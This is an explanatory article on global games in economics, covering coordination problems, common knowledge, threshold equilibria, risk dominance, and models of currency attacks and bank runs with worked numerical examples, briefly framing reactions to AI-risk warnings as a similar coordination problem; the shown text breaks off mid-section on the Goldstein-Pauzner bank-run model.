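# Global games and the weight of public signals: from bank runs to official statements about AI risk

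## What is a coordination problem, and why can it end in more than one way?

In economics, a coordination game is a situation in which each person's best choice depends on how many others make the same choice. The usual example is a run on a sound bank. A depositor who doesn't need her money yet does best to leave it in the bank if the others do too. But the bank has lent out most of its deposits and loses money if it has to call in the loans early, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does better to withdraw first. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents a model of this problem in which a run can bring down a healthy bank, and the people who join the run include some who would have preferred to leave their money in.

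People who hear warnings about artificial intelligence may be in a similar position. A government or a developer might make the sacrifices needed to act on a danger if enough others did too, but refuse to make them alone. A public warning would then matter partly because it affected what each expected the others to do.

The theory of global games deals with coordination when nobody sees the facts perfectly. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993 for two players, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied it to large groups of speculators and depositors. Its best-known results are that a little private uncertainty about the facts can make such a group act at a definite threshold, and that a public announcement can move the group more than the information in it justifies. Both results come from a game that a reader can solve by hand.

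### The investment game

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project without seeing the other's decision. The number θ measures how good the project is. A player who stays out gets a payoff of 0 for certain. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests, and θ − 1 if the other stays out. Each player wants the highest payoff.

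| One player's payoff | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Suppose for now that both players know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, investing pays more than 0 even for a player who invests alone. Investing is a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does, so both invest. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even if both players invest, so staying out is dominant and both stay out.

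Between 0 and 1 there is no dominant action. Take θ = 0.6. If both invest, each gets 0.6, and a player who backed out would drop to 0, so neither wants to change. If both stay out, each gets 0, and a player who invested alone would drop to −0.4, so again neither wants to change. Game theorists use the term Nash equilibrium for a set of choices, one per player, from which nobody can gain by departing alone. The middle range has two of them. (Strictly there is a third, in which each player invests at random with probability 1 − θ and so leaves the other indifferent. Economists tend to ignore it. Diamond and Dybvig set aside its counterpart in their bank as "not economically meaningful".)

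Both players prefer the equilibrium in which they both invest, but doubt about each other can keep them from it. A player who thinks the other will invest with probability p expects to earn pθ + (1 − p)(θ − 1), which simplifies to θ − 1 + p. Investing is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than 1 − θ. At θ = 0.6, a player needs to be more than 40% confident that the other will invest. At θ = 0.1, both would still gain from investing together, but each needs to be more than 90% confident that the other will do so.

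The game extends to a large crowd. Let l be the share of the others who invest, from 0 to 1. An investor now gets θ − 1 + l, and someone who stays out still gets 0. The investor's payoff is θ if everyone else invests and θ − 1 if no one else does, so the three ranges are the same as before. In the middle range, the tipping point is l = 1 − θ. A player should invest if they expect a larger share of the others to invest, and stay out if they expect a smaller share.

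The two equilibria arise from strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive as more others take it. Yildiz's *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, defines it as the condition that the gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one does not shrink when others move to higher actions. Here the gain from investing is θ − 1 + l, which rises one for one with l, the share who invest.

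Bank depositors play the same game. *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) describes a simplified bank in which a depositor who can wait gets 0 by withdrawing now and r − w by waiting, where r reflects the return on the bank's loans and w is the share of such depositors who withdraw. The share who stay is l = 1 − w, so the payoff from waiting equals r − 1 + l. A run is the equilibrium in which they all withdraw even though they would all do better if they all waited, just as a group can stay out of a project that is worth doing together.

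In *Rational Ritual*, a book on ceremonies and publicity, Chwe (2001) distinguishes coordination problems from free-rider problems. In a free-rider problem, each person would rather leave the work to others, however many of them take part. Herders who overgraze a common field are free riders, and it takes laws or social sanctions to stop them. In a coordination problem, nobody's motives need to change, because each person is willing to take part once the others do. The participants can also want different things. Chwe's example is a protest with militants who will march with a handful of companions, moderates who need a big turnout to think it reasonable, and hangers-on who just like crowds. All of them find marching more attractive when more people march. Someone who wants to go to the beach only when it is empty faces the reverse case, called strategic substitutes, in which an action becomes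 less attractive as more people take it.

### Why a crisis could be possible at any time

Two equilibria explain how a sound bank can fail, but not why it fails at a particular time after years of calm. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that in their model the choice between calm and a run could depend on anything that all depositors observe, and they gave a bad earnings report, a gloomy government forecast and sunspots as examples. Once people have deposited their money, anything that makes them expect a run will cause one.

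Economists who studied currencies had reached a similar conclusion. Many governments have pegged their currency, promising to exchange it at a fixed rate and holding reserves of foreign money to back the promise. Older models, beginning with Paul Krugman's in 1979, predicted when speculators would rush to buy the remaining reserves of a government whose policies were bound to exhaust them. Obstfeld (1984), in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, showed that a run could also break a peg that might otherwise have lasted forever. In his model, the public expects the central bank to turn to inflationary policy if a run drains its reserves. Anyone still holding the currency after a successful run would then take a loss, so each holder joins a run if the others do. Without that expectation, the currency would rise after a run, and nobody would join one.

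Obstfeld then had to specify how often runs occur, so he assumed that each period a random draw, unconnected with the economy, decides whether the public will run if conditions allow. Any probability from zero up to some limit gives an equilibrium as long as everyone believes in it, and the model gives no basis for choosing among them.

In later work, *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) tied the danger more closely to the government's own troubles, describing a government for which high unemployment may make defending the peg too painful. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, credit him with emphasising a division of economic conditions into three ranges, which match those of the investment game with "attack" in place of "invest". When conditions are bad enough, the government gives up the peg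 even if nobody attacks. When they are good enough, the currency would fall so little that speculators could not recover the cost of attacking. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack": the peg survives if few speculators sell and falls if all of them do. Chamley (2012) compares the speculators to stag hunters because they succeed only by acting together, when their combined reserves are far larger than the central bank's.

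A currency can be vulnerable to attack long before an attack happens. By the accounts that Morris and Shin cite, the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked the currencies of several European countries, had been vulnerable for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its crisis. Concerted selling at any point in those periods would have forced the authorities to give way. To explain why each crisis came when it did, economists had to point to some event outside the model that shifted expectations.

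The gap caused other problems, which Morris and Shin set out in their 2001 paper. If sunspots determine the equilibrium, the theory gives no reason why a weak bank should be more likely to suffer a run than a strong one when both lie in the middle range. The gap also limits what the theory can say about policy. If the government in their simple bank model charges depositors a 10% penalty for withdrawing early, the range of r in which both equilibria exist shifts from between 0 and 1 to between about −0.11 and 0.89. The penalty makes a bank with r just under 1 safe from runs, but the theory can't predict whether a bank at 0.5 will suffer one, with or without the penalty.

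Some economists thought the gap was smaller than it looked. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* argues that the timing is arbitrary in the newer models because they leave out any long-run decline in the economy. If people know that conditions will or might get worse, multiple equilibria are possible in fewer cases, and perhaps in none. That seems right for a peg in visible and steady decline, where nobody wants to be the last one holding the currency. It applies less well to the case Obstfeld began with, a peg that could have lasted indefinitely.

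Morris and Shin looked for the problem in the models' assumptions about information. In these models, speculators and depositors knew the facts exactly, knew that everyone else knew them, and in equilibrium were certain what everyone else would do. Economists had made these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, but the assumptions also allowed a whole crowd to switch from one set of beliefs to the other at the same time.

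### Signals, and what people know about each other

To relax those assumptions, we need a few definitions, all of which a single bank can illustrate. The state, θ, is the underlying fact that matters to everyone but that nobody sees directly. In this example, it is how much the bank's loans will pay back.

A private signal, x, is a noisy reading of the state that only one person sees, such as what a depositor hears from a cousin in the bank's loan department. It equals the state plus an error that is independent of everyone else's. The standard deviation of these errors, σ, is roughly their typical size. A public signal, y, is a noisy reading that everyone sees and that everyone knows everyone sees, such as a regulator's report read out on the evening news. Its error has standard deviation τ, and all the depositors share the same error because there is only one report.

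The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so β = 1/σ² for private signals and α = 1/τ² for public ones. If the cousins' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the regulator's 0.25, their precisions are 4 and 16. When errors are normally distributed and there is no other information, the best estimate of the state is the precision-weighted average (αy + βx)/(α + β). Here, that puts 80% of the weight on the regulator's report and 20% on the cousin.

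Besides judging the bank itself, a depositor needs a view of what the other depositors think, and of what they think she thinks. These are called higher-order beliefs. If depositors believe that the others have probably heard the bank is weak, they can empty it even though each of them privately trusts it. Morris and Shin make the same point about currencies, where everyone may know that the fundamentals are sound without everyone knowing that the others know it too.

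A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that the whole class knows.

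That can be enough to change what people do, as an old puzzle in the same article shows. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that someone was messy, but neither knew whether the other knew it, because if her own face were clean, the other would see no messy face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have realized she was the messy one and wiped at once. Each concludes that her own face is messy, and at the second ring both wipe. Without the announcement, they might never have done so.

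The manager of a bank with a thousand nervous depositors could write to each of them separately that the bank can meet every claim. A depositor who believes the message may still fear that her neighbours never got it, because it does not show who else received it. If the manager instead reads the same sentence aloud in a hall with all thousand present, each depositor hears it, sees the others hearing it, and knows that they can see her. Both methods give the depositors the same information about the bank, but the public reading also lets each of them know what the others have heard. Chwe draws the same contrast between a carbon copy of an email, which shows each recipient the list of the others, and a blind carbon copy, which hides it.

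Chwe also gives an example from the 1996 Republican primary, when callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they mirrored the campaign's television advertisements. Chwe replies that a voter who picked up the phone had little idea whether anyone else had received such a call, whereas someone watching an advertisement knows that other people are watching it too. He adds that this difference would remain even if fewer people had seen the advertisement than took the calls.

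Private confirmations may not replace an announcement in the hall, even if the depositors reply to the manager, the manager acknowledges the replies, and so on. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with two players, only one of whom learns which of two coordination games they are in. The players build up a long but finite chain of "I know that you know that I know". However long the chain, their strategic situation remains very different from one with common knowledge.

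## How does private doubt produce a single threshold for action?

Rubinstein's players fall short of common knowledge because of the way they exchange messages. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, instead blurred the payoffs themselves. In their version of the investment game, each player sees only a private signal x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and there is no public signal. Before the signals arrive, both players regard every value of θ as equally likely. (No proper probability distribution covers the whole number line evenly, but this does no harm here, because players only use the beliefs they hold after seeing a signal.)

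A player learns from her signal about both the project and the other player. When σ = 0.1, a player who sees 0.6 estimates θ at 0.6, give or take 0.1. She also estimates the other player's signal at 0.6, but with a wider margin of √2 times σ, or about 0.14, because each signal has its own error.

### Eliminating strategies round by round

A strategy here is a rule that gives an action for every possible signal. *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) sets out the proof clearly. The proof assumes only that each player is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on, not that the players expect any particular behaviour from each other. It then removes the strategies that no such player would use.

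A player whose signal is above 1 expects to profit even if the other player never invests, so she invests. A player whose signal is below 0 expects a loss even if the other player always invests, so she stays out. This does not yet determine what a player does when her signal is between 0 and 1.

A player with a signal of 0.9 knows that the other player invests whenever his signal is above 1, and with σ = 0.1 she puts the chance of that at about 24%. At worst, he stays out at every lower signal. Her expected payoff is her estimate of θ minus the probability that he stays out, so it is at least 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14, and she invests. The same argument works for every signal down to about 0.852, where the probability that the other player's signal is below 1 is also 0.852 and her worst-case payoff is 0. A symmetric argument rules out investing at any signal below 0.148.

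Each player can work this out about the other and use the new bounds to narrow them again. A player with a signal of 0.8 could not be sure of a profit while the other might stay out at any signal below 1, but she can be sure once she knows that he invests at any signal above 0.852. The bounds narrow as follows:

| Round | Every surviving strategy stays out below | Every surviving strategy invests above |
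|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |

To find each new bound, suppose the other player invests only above some cutoff k. The lowest signal at which investing breaks even is then the b that solves b = Φ((k − b)/(√2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bounds stop moving only when b equals k, and the equation then gives b = Φ(0) = ½. At σ = 0.1, every round removes between a quarter and a third of the remaining distance, so both bounds converge on ½. The only strategy left is to invest if the signal is above ½ and stay out if it is below. This is a threshold strategy, a rule to act if and only if one's signal is beyond a fixed cutoff.

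The cutoff does not depend on σ, as long as σ is above 0. With σ = 0.01, the second round lowers the upper bound only to about 0.973, and the process takes many more rounds, but it still ends at ½. With σ = 0, the upper bound stays at 1, the lower bound stays at 0, and both of the old equilibria return.

The calculation for a large crowd is the same, except that it uses the expected share of the others who stay out instead of the probability that one opponent stays out. When the state is θ, the share who invest is 1 − Φ((½ − θ)/σ). With σ = 0.1, 84% of the crowd invests at θ = 0.6 and 16% at θ = 0.4. With σ = 0.01, almost everyone invests at 0.6 and almost no one at 0.4. The state alone determines what the crowd does, so the sunspots of the older models have no role.

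### Why the cutoff is one half

A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff needs to know how many others have signals above it and will therefore invest. From her signal, she knows roughly how good the project is, but not whether her own error was high or low compared with theirs. She is as likely to be the most optimistic person in the crowd as the most pessimistic, or anywhere in between, so she thinks every share of others investing, from none to all, is equally likely. Morris and Shin call this the Laplacian belief, after the mathematician Laplace, who suggested treating unknown events as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them.

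In this model the belief follows from the signals. Suppose the player's signal x is exactly the cutoff, so the others invest if their signals are above x. If the state is θ, the share of the others who invest is 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ). This share is less than some fraction z whenever θ is less than x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. After seeing x, she believes θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ, so the probability that θ is that low is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)), which equals z. Whatever the size of σ, she puts a 10% chance on fewer than 10% of the others investing, a 60% chance on fewer than 60%, and so on.

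Depositors and investors probably don't work through seven rounds of elimination in their heads, but Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler procedure gives the same answer. A player can estimate θ from the signal, suppose that every share of others investing is equally likely, and choose the better action. Under that supposition, the average share is ½ and the expected payoff from investing is x − ½, so the player invests when x is above ½.

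Away from the cutoff, the supposition is wrong but still leads to the right action. With σ = 0.1, a player who sees 0.7 should expect about 92% of the others to invest, and one who sees 0.3 should expect about 8%. If both instead assume an average of 50%, the first still invests and the second still stays out.

The rule extends to games with other payoffs. Let π(l, θ) be the gain from acting rather than not acting when a share l of the others act. The cutoff is the state θ at which the average of π over all values of l from 0 to 1 is zero. In the investment game, π is θ − 1 + l, and its average is θ − ½, so the cutoff is ½.

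### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed risk dominance as a standard for choosing between two equilibria. It compares what the players would lose by abandoning each equilibrium alone. For two players with two actions each, Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, define the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the larger product of these losses. In the investment game, a player who abandons joint investment loses θ, and one who abandons joint inaction loses 1 − θ. Investing is therefore risk-dominant when θ² is greater than (1 − θ)², that is, when θ is above ½. If the two players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant action is also the better reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action.

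When the two players' payoffs differ, it is easier to work with how confident each must be that the other will act before acting too. Oyama (2024) shows in the lecture slides *Global Games* that acting is risk-dominant exactly when these two required confidence levels add up to less than 1. For example, both act if one needs to be 70% sure and the other 20%, but neither acts if the second needs to be 40% sure, because the sum is then 1.1.

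The slides also prove why the sum of the two players' required confidences matters. Suppose each player sees a signal exactly at their own cutoff. If the first player's cutoff is a little higher than the second's, she is fairly confident that his signal is above his cutoff, and he is correspondingly doubtful that her signal is above her cutoff. These two probabilities add up to exactly 1, whatever the shape of the noise. A player at her cutoff is indifferent, so her probability equals the confidence she needs to act. The two required confidences must therefore also add up to 1, and as the noise shrinks, the cutoffs converge on the state where they do.

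Carlsson and van Damme's theorem covers every two-player, two-action game in which each player sees all the payoffs with a small error. As the errors vanish, iterated elimination leaves a single outcome at almost every set of payoffs. If the game without noise has just one Nash equilibrium, the players choose it. If it has two strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviated alone would be strictly worse off, they choose the risk-dominant one. Under mild technical conditions, the result doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or the players' initial beliefs about the payoffs.

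### Larger groups and more choices

Morris and Shin list five conditions on the payoffs in a game where many players each choose between two actions. Most of the conditions are easy to accept, but each is needed for part of the proof.

- Acting never becomes less attractive when more others act. If this fails at the cutoff, then for some shapes of noise no equilibrium with a single common cutoff exists. A weaker condition, that the gain from acting changes sign only once as the share rises, is enough for exactly one such equilibrium if higher signals always point to higher states, but it may leave room for equilibria of other kinds. For the opposite case, in which acting becomes less attractive as others join in, *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves a uniqueness result that relies on players having different payoffs and knowing how they differ.
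- Acting never becomes less attractive when the state improves. Otherwise a person might act on a middling signal and hold back on a high one, and the surviving strategies would not have to be thresholds.
- A person with the Laplacian belief is indifferent at exactly one state. If there were a whole stretch of such states, any point in it could serve as the cutoff.
- At extreme states, each action is best whatever others do. Elimination has nowhere to start without them. If everyone knew that θ lay between 0.1 and 0.9, "always invest" and "never invest" would both survive.
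- Small changes in a person's signal, or in her beliefs about the others, have only a small effect on her expected gain. If the gain could jump from negative to positive, there might be no indifferent person for the proof to work with. The condition does allow for payoffs that jump at a particular share, such as those from a peg that collapses once enough people sell.

The extreme states don't have to be likely, or even close to the actual state. The cutoff in the investment game, ½, is midway between the two extremes only by coincidence. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that when the noise is very small, the outcome at a given state depends only on the payoffs at that state and on the distribution of the noise. If the project improved so slowly above θ = ½ that investing became dominant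 only at θ = 10, the cutoff would still be ½.

The assumption that every θ is equally likely beforehand also matters less than it seems to. If σ is small enough, a signal narrows θ to a small range, and any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a range that small. This argument requires private signals to be precise compared with what everybody knows in common, so it can fail when public signals are precise. Although the players don't have common knowledge of θ, they do have common knowledge of how nature draws θ and how the signals work. Morris and Shin concede that this assumption is hard to defend literally in a theory meant to get away from common knowledge. They value the noise because it is a manageable way to generate a rich set of higher-order beliefs.

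Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the theorem to any number of players and actions, with payoffs that can differ between players. Under conditions much like the five above, a single strategy for each player survives as the noise vanishes. But they found that the surviving strategies can depend on how the noise is distributed, which is impossible with two players and two actions. In one of their examples, two players with identical payoffs and four actions each settle together on one equilibrium under some distributions and on another under others. An analyst who doesn't know the distribution can't predict the equilibrium of that game, even though each distribution gives a unique one.

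The shape of the noise does not matter in symmetric games with two actions and any number of players, or with three actions and two players. It can matter even with three players and two actions if the players' payoffs differ. It also matters in a model of currency attacks with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the small ones.

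Basteck and colleagues show that some larger games can be solved by splitting them into pairs of neighbouring actions. In their example, three lenders each either keep 1 or lend it to a firm. An unsecured loan pays back 0 if neither of the others lends, ⅔ if one does, and 2 if both do. A lender who thinks these three cases equally likely expects 8/9 from lending, less than 1, so nobody lends, even though each would get 2 if they all did. The firm can also offer secured loans, which pay less if the project succeeds but more if it fails. By the same calculation, with the terms in the paper, a secured loan beats no loan (10/9 against 1) and an unsecured loan beats a secured one (14/9 against 13/9). All three lenders end up making unsecured loans, because the secured option makes it safer to count on the others even though nobody takes it.

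Private doubt can have the same effect when it concerns something other than payoffs. In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) model people deciding whether to subscribe to an online platform without knowing how many potential subscribers there are. In one example, subscribing is worthless if nobody else does. When the expected number of people is between about 1.07 and 6.41, it is an equilibrium for everyone undecided to join, and also for none of them to join. If each person gets a slightly noisy private signal about the expected number, only one equilibrium remains.

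### Where everyone could gain and nobody acts

The unique outcome is often a bad one. In the investment game, both players gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but with very small noise they invest only when θ is above ½. When θ is 0.4, for example, both stay out and each forgoes a payoff of 0.4.

Many game theorists would expect sensible players to reach the better equilibrium without talking, because the players know that they would persuade each other to choose it if they could talk. In their stag hunt paper, Carlsson and van Damme reply that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational as a group. They give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both would gain by accepting, but each needs to be more than 90% sure that the other will accept, and Carlsson and van Damme think many people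 would hesitate even after talking it over.

Morris and Shin accept that repeated play or institutions often help people do better than the model predicts. Letting both players announce their signals before choosing can help too, depending on their payoffs. If a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's investing, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and invest whenever it benefits them jointly. If she gains a little, she wants the other to invest regardless of what she plans to do herself, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

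The inefficiency persists even when the players know a great deal about each other. Suppose σ is 0.006 and both players see a signal of 0.4. Each is then at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of it, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, they could safely invest together. But neither invests, because 0.4 is below the cutoff. Here each further level of belief requires a signal about 0.02 higher, and 0.4 is too low for the eleventh. Smaller noise would allow more levels, but always a finite number.

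### The electronic mail game

In 1989, four years before Carlsson and van Damme's theorem appeared, Rubinstein showed how much the missing levels can matter. In his game, two players face either a good situation or a bad one, and the bad one is more likely. In the good situation, each player gains if both act, but a player who acts alone loses more than that gain. In the bad situation, acting is never better than holding back.

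Only the first player learns whether the situation is good. If it is, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer, his automatically confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1%, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player can see how many messages their own computer has sent. After a typical exchange, both know that the situation is good, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels.

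Suppose the first player holds back in the bad situation. If the second player receives nothing, the situation is most likely bad, so he holds back too. Now suppose the first player knows the situation is good, but her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message or his confirmation was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because his confirmation could be lost only if her message had arrived. She therefore thinks there is a slightly more than 50% chance that he has received nothing and will hold back. She would lose more by acting alone than she would gain by acting together, so she holds back as well. A second player whose confirmation goes unanswered reasons the same way about her, and the argument repeats at every later message. Neither player ever acts, however many messages get through.

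As in the investment game, a player on the margin thinks the odds are roughly even that the other is one step behind. Even odds do not justify acting when the loss from acting alone is greater than the gain from acting together, in which case acting is risk-dominated. If the loss were clearly smaller than the gain, the same messages would be enough for the players to act together.

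## How do the models explain currency attacks and bank runs?

To explain currency attacks and bank runs, economists kept the reasoning of the investment game and changed its payoffs. The result is a regime-change game, a coordination game in which a currency peg, bank or government falls if enough people attack it.

### The currency model

In Morris and Shin's 1998 model, a government pegs its currency at a rate e*. Without support, the currency would float to a lower rate ζ(θ), which rises with the strength of the economy, θ. Each of many small speculators either does nothing or attacks by selling one unit of the currency short, which means borrowing it, selling it at the pegged rate and hoping to buy it back for less. Short selling costs t in fees and interest. A speculator who attacks therefore gets e* − ζ(θ) − t if the peg breaks and −t if it holds, while one who does nothing gets 0.

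The government decides whether to defend the peg after seeing how many speculators have attacked. Its cost of defending is higher when more speculators attack and lower when the economy is stronger. The government gives up when this cost reaches the value it places on the peg. This determines a(θ), the smallest share of speculators whose attack will break the peg when the economy is in state θ.

A stronger economy discourages attacks in two ways: more speculators have to join in, and each gains less if they succeed. Speculators therefore attack when their signals are low. One whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has the Laplacian belief. She puts a 70% chance on at least 30% of the others attacking, and in general a chance of 1 − a(θ) on at least a(θ) of them attacking. When the noise is very small, she is indifferent at the state where that chance times the gain equals the cost:

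(1 − a(θ))(e* − ζ(θ)) = t

Only one state satisfies this equation, because the left side falls steadily as θ rises through the middle range, starting above t and ending below it. At the bottom of the range, a(θ) is 0, so the left side is the whole gain, which is more than t. At the top, the gain has shrunk to t, and multiplying it by 1 − a(θ) brings the left side below t. The peg falls in every state below the threshold and survives in every state above it. Heinemann and Illing (2000) proved in *Speculative Attacks* that the equilibrium remains unique even if speculators can observe sunspots.

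### A peg that falls at 0.8

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) uses a version of the model with easier arithmetic. The gain from a successful attack is always 1, and a(θ) = θ, so the peg breaks if the share of speculators who sell is at least θ. If θ is above 1, the peg holds even if every speculator sells. The threshold equation becomes 1 − θ = t, so with t = 0.2 the peg breaks whenever θ is below 0.8.

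In this version the threshold is the same whatever the size of the noise. If the errors are normal with σ = 0.1, each speculator attacks on any signal below about 0.884, with these results:

| State θ | Share needed to break the peg | Share who attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | almost 100% | falls |
| 0.5 | 50% | almost 100% | falls |
| 0.7 | 70% | 97% | falls |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | just falls |
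| 0.85 | 85% | 63% | survives |
| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | survives |

The peg falls at θ = 0.7, even though it could withstand selling by two-thirds of the market. If only a tenth of speculators ever attacked, the peg would survive in every state above 0.1. The threshold is so high because a speculator stands to gain 0.8 and lose only 0.2, so a 20% chance of success is enough to justify attacking. If an attack cost 0.5 instead of 0.2, the threshold would drop to 0.5.

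Morris and Shin's original paper wrongly stated that, with very small noise, the threshold is where half the gain equals the cost. They reasoned that the cutoff signal and the threshold state become almost equal, so a speculator at the cutoff should think the true state equally likely to be on either side of the threshold. Heinemann (2000), in a comment in the same journal, pointed out that the gap between the two shrinks only in proportion to the noise. In the example above, the gap is about 0.084 when σ is 0.1 and about 0.0084 when σ is 0.01. In both cases the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, so a speculator there puts the chance of success at 20%. The original formula is right only if an attack needs exactly half the speculators to succeed.

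The correction reversed one of the paper's conclusions about policy. The original formula didn't include a(θ), the share of speculators needed to break the peg, so Morris and Shin concluded that speculators' combined funds hardly matter when speculators are well informed, and that direct controls on capital work best when information is unclear. In the corrected formula, anything that changes the share needed also moves the threshold. If speculators' combined funds doubled in the simple case, half the share of them could break the peg, and the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. Capital controls can therefore protect a peg even when everyone has good information about the economy. Morris and Shin accepted the correction and thanked Heinemann for it in their survey.

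A tax on currency trades also lowers the threshold, because it raises the transaction cost t. Heinemann showed that the tax lowers the threshold most when the gain from an attack and the share of speculators needed for it to succeed vary little with the state of the economy.

### Why reserves work through expectations

Suppose the government obtains extra reserves, or a line of credit with foreign banks, so that in every state an extra 10% of all speculators must sell to break the peg. The threshold then falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In a state of 0.75 with very small noise, 75% of speculators had to sell to break the peg before the change, and almost all did. Now 85% have to sell. The peg would still fall if they all sold as before, but it survives because they no longer sell.

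If speculators kept to their old cutoff, the reserves would save the peg only in states where the attack had barely succeeded. Those states lie between about 0.77 and 0.8 when σ = 0.1, and between about 0.796 and 0.8 when σ = 0.01. The rest of the fall to 0.7 comes from speculators becoming more cautious, partly because each expects the others to be. Morris and Shin call the effect of reserves "entirely strategic" when noise is very small, meaning that the reserves build confidence but never defeat an actual attack.

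Speculators therefore have to know about the reserves, because money they had never heard of would not change their cutoff. Morris and Shin (1998) suggest that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of its size. This is an interpretation of the episode rather than a result of their model, because the speculators in the model receive only private signals.

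In the paper, Morris and Shin also discuss why a vulnerable currency comes under attack at one time and not another. The simplest answer is that θ has fallen below the threshold. They add that news might set off a crisis even if it contains no information about the economy. As long as speculators have common knowledge that the peg is sustainable, they can all hold back, even when θ is below the threshold. News that each of them reads slightly differently destroys that common knowledge, and attack is then the only equilibrium. Morris and Shin give as a possible example the rumours of political trouble in the Mexican province of Chiapas, which many people blamed for the crisis of 1994. The idea is hard to test because some ambiguous news always precedes a crisis.

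### One large trader

During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, and the financier George Soros quarreled bitterly in public over the role of large traders in such crises. To study this question, Corsetti and colleagues gave one trader a share λ of the selling power in the simple case and divided the rest among small traders. When everyone has very precise information, the large trader never makes the peg safer, and how much he weakens it depends on how his information compares with that of the small traders.

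If a large trader with a share λ of the market is far better informed than the small traders, the threshold below which an attack succeeds rises from 1 − t to 1 − t + λt. He attacks whenever joining in would make the attack succeed, so a small trader only has to judge whether the state is below the threshold. When the state is exactly at the threshold, a share 1 − t of the small traders attack, just as they would without him, and he adds his full share, λ. With t = 0.2, a large trader who controls a tenth of the market raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.82, and one who controls half of it raises it to 0.9. If he is far worse informed than the small traders, he has no effect until λ exceeds t. In that case, with t still at 0.2, a large trader who controls half the market raises the threshold to 0.875.

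The large trader matters much more if the small traders see him move first. When he is far better informed, they copy him and ignore their own signals. If he attacks, the peg falls in any state up to 1, and if he holds back, it survives in any state above 0. His size then makes no difference, because they follow him for his information. When he is far worse informed, they learn nothing about the economy from his move, only whether his money is in the attack. With t = 0.2 and a large trader who controls a quarter of the market, the threshold is 0.85 if he has attacked and 0.6 if he has not.

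These results are clear-cut only when the noise is very small. With more noise, adding a large trader might make collapse more likely in some states and less likely in others. The model also assumes that the large trader profits when the currency falls. Corsetti and colleagues note that an American pension fund with shares in the country would prefer no attack, and that the fund's presence could make one less likely.

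### The bank run

In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) changed Diamond and Dybvig's model by making the bank's investments risky and giving each depositor a private signal about them.

Each depositor puts in 1, which the bank invests. Each unit invested returns 1 if the bank cashes it early. If the bank holds it to maturity, it returns R with probability p(θ), which is higher in better states, and otherwise returns nothing. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises a fixed payment r to anyone who withdraws early and pays people in the order they arrive until the money runs out. Those who waited split whatever is left at maturity equally.

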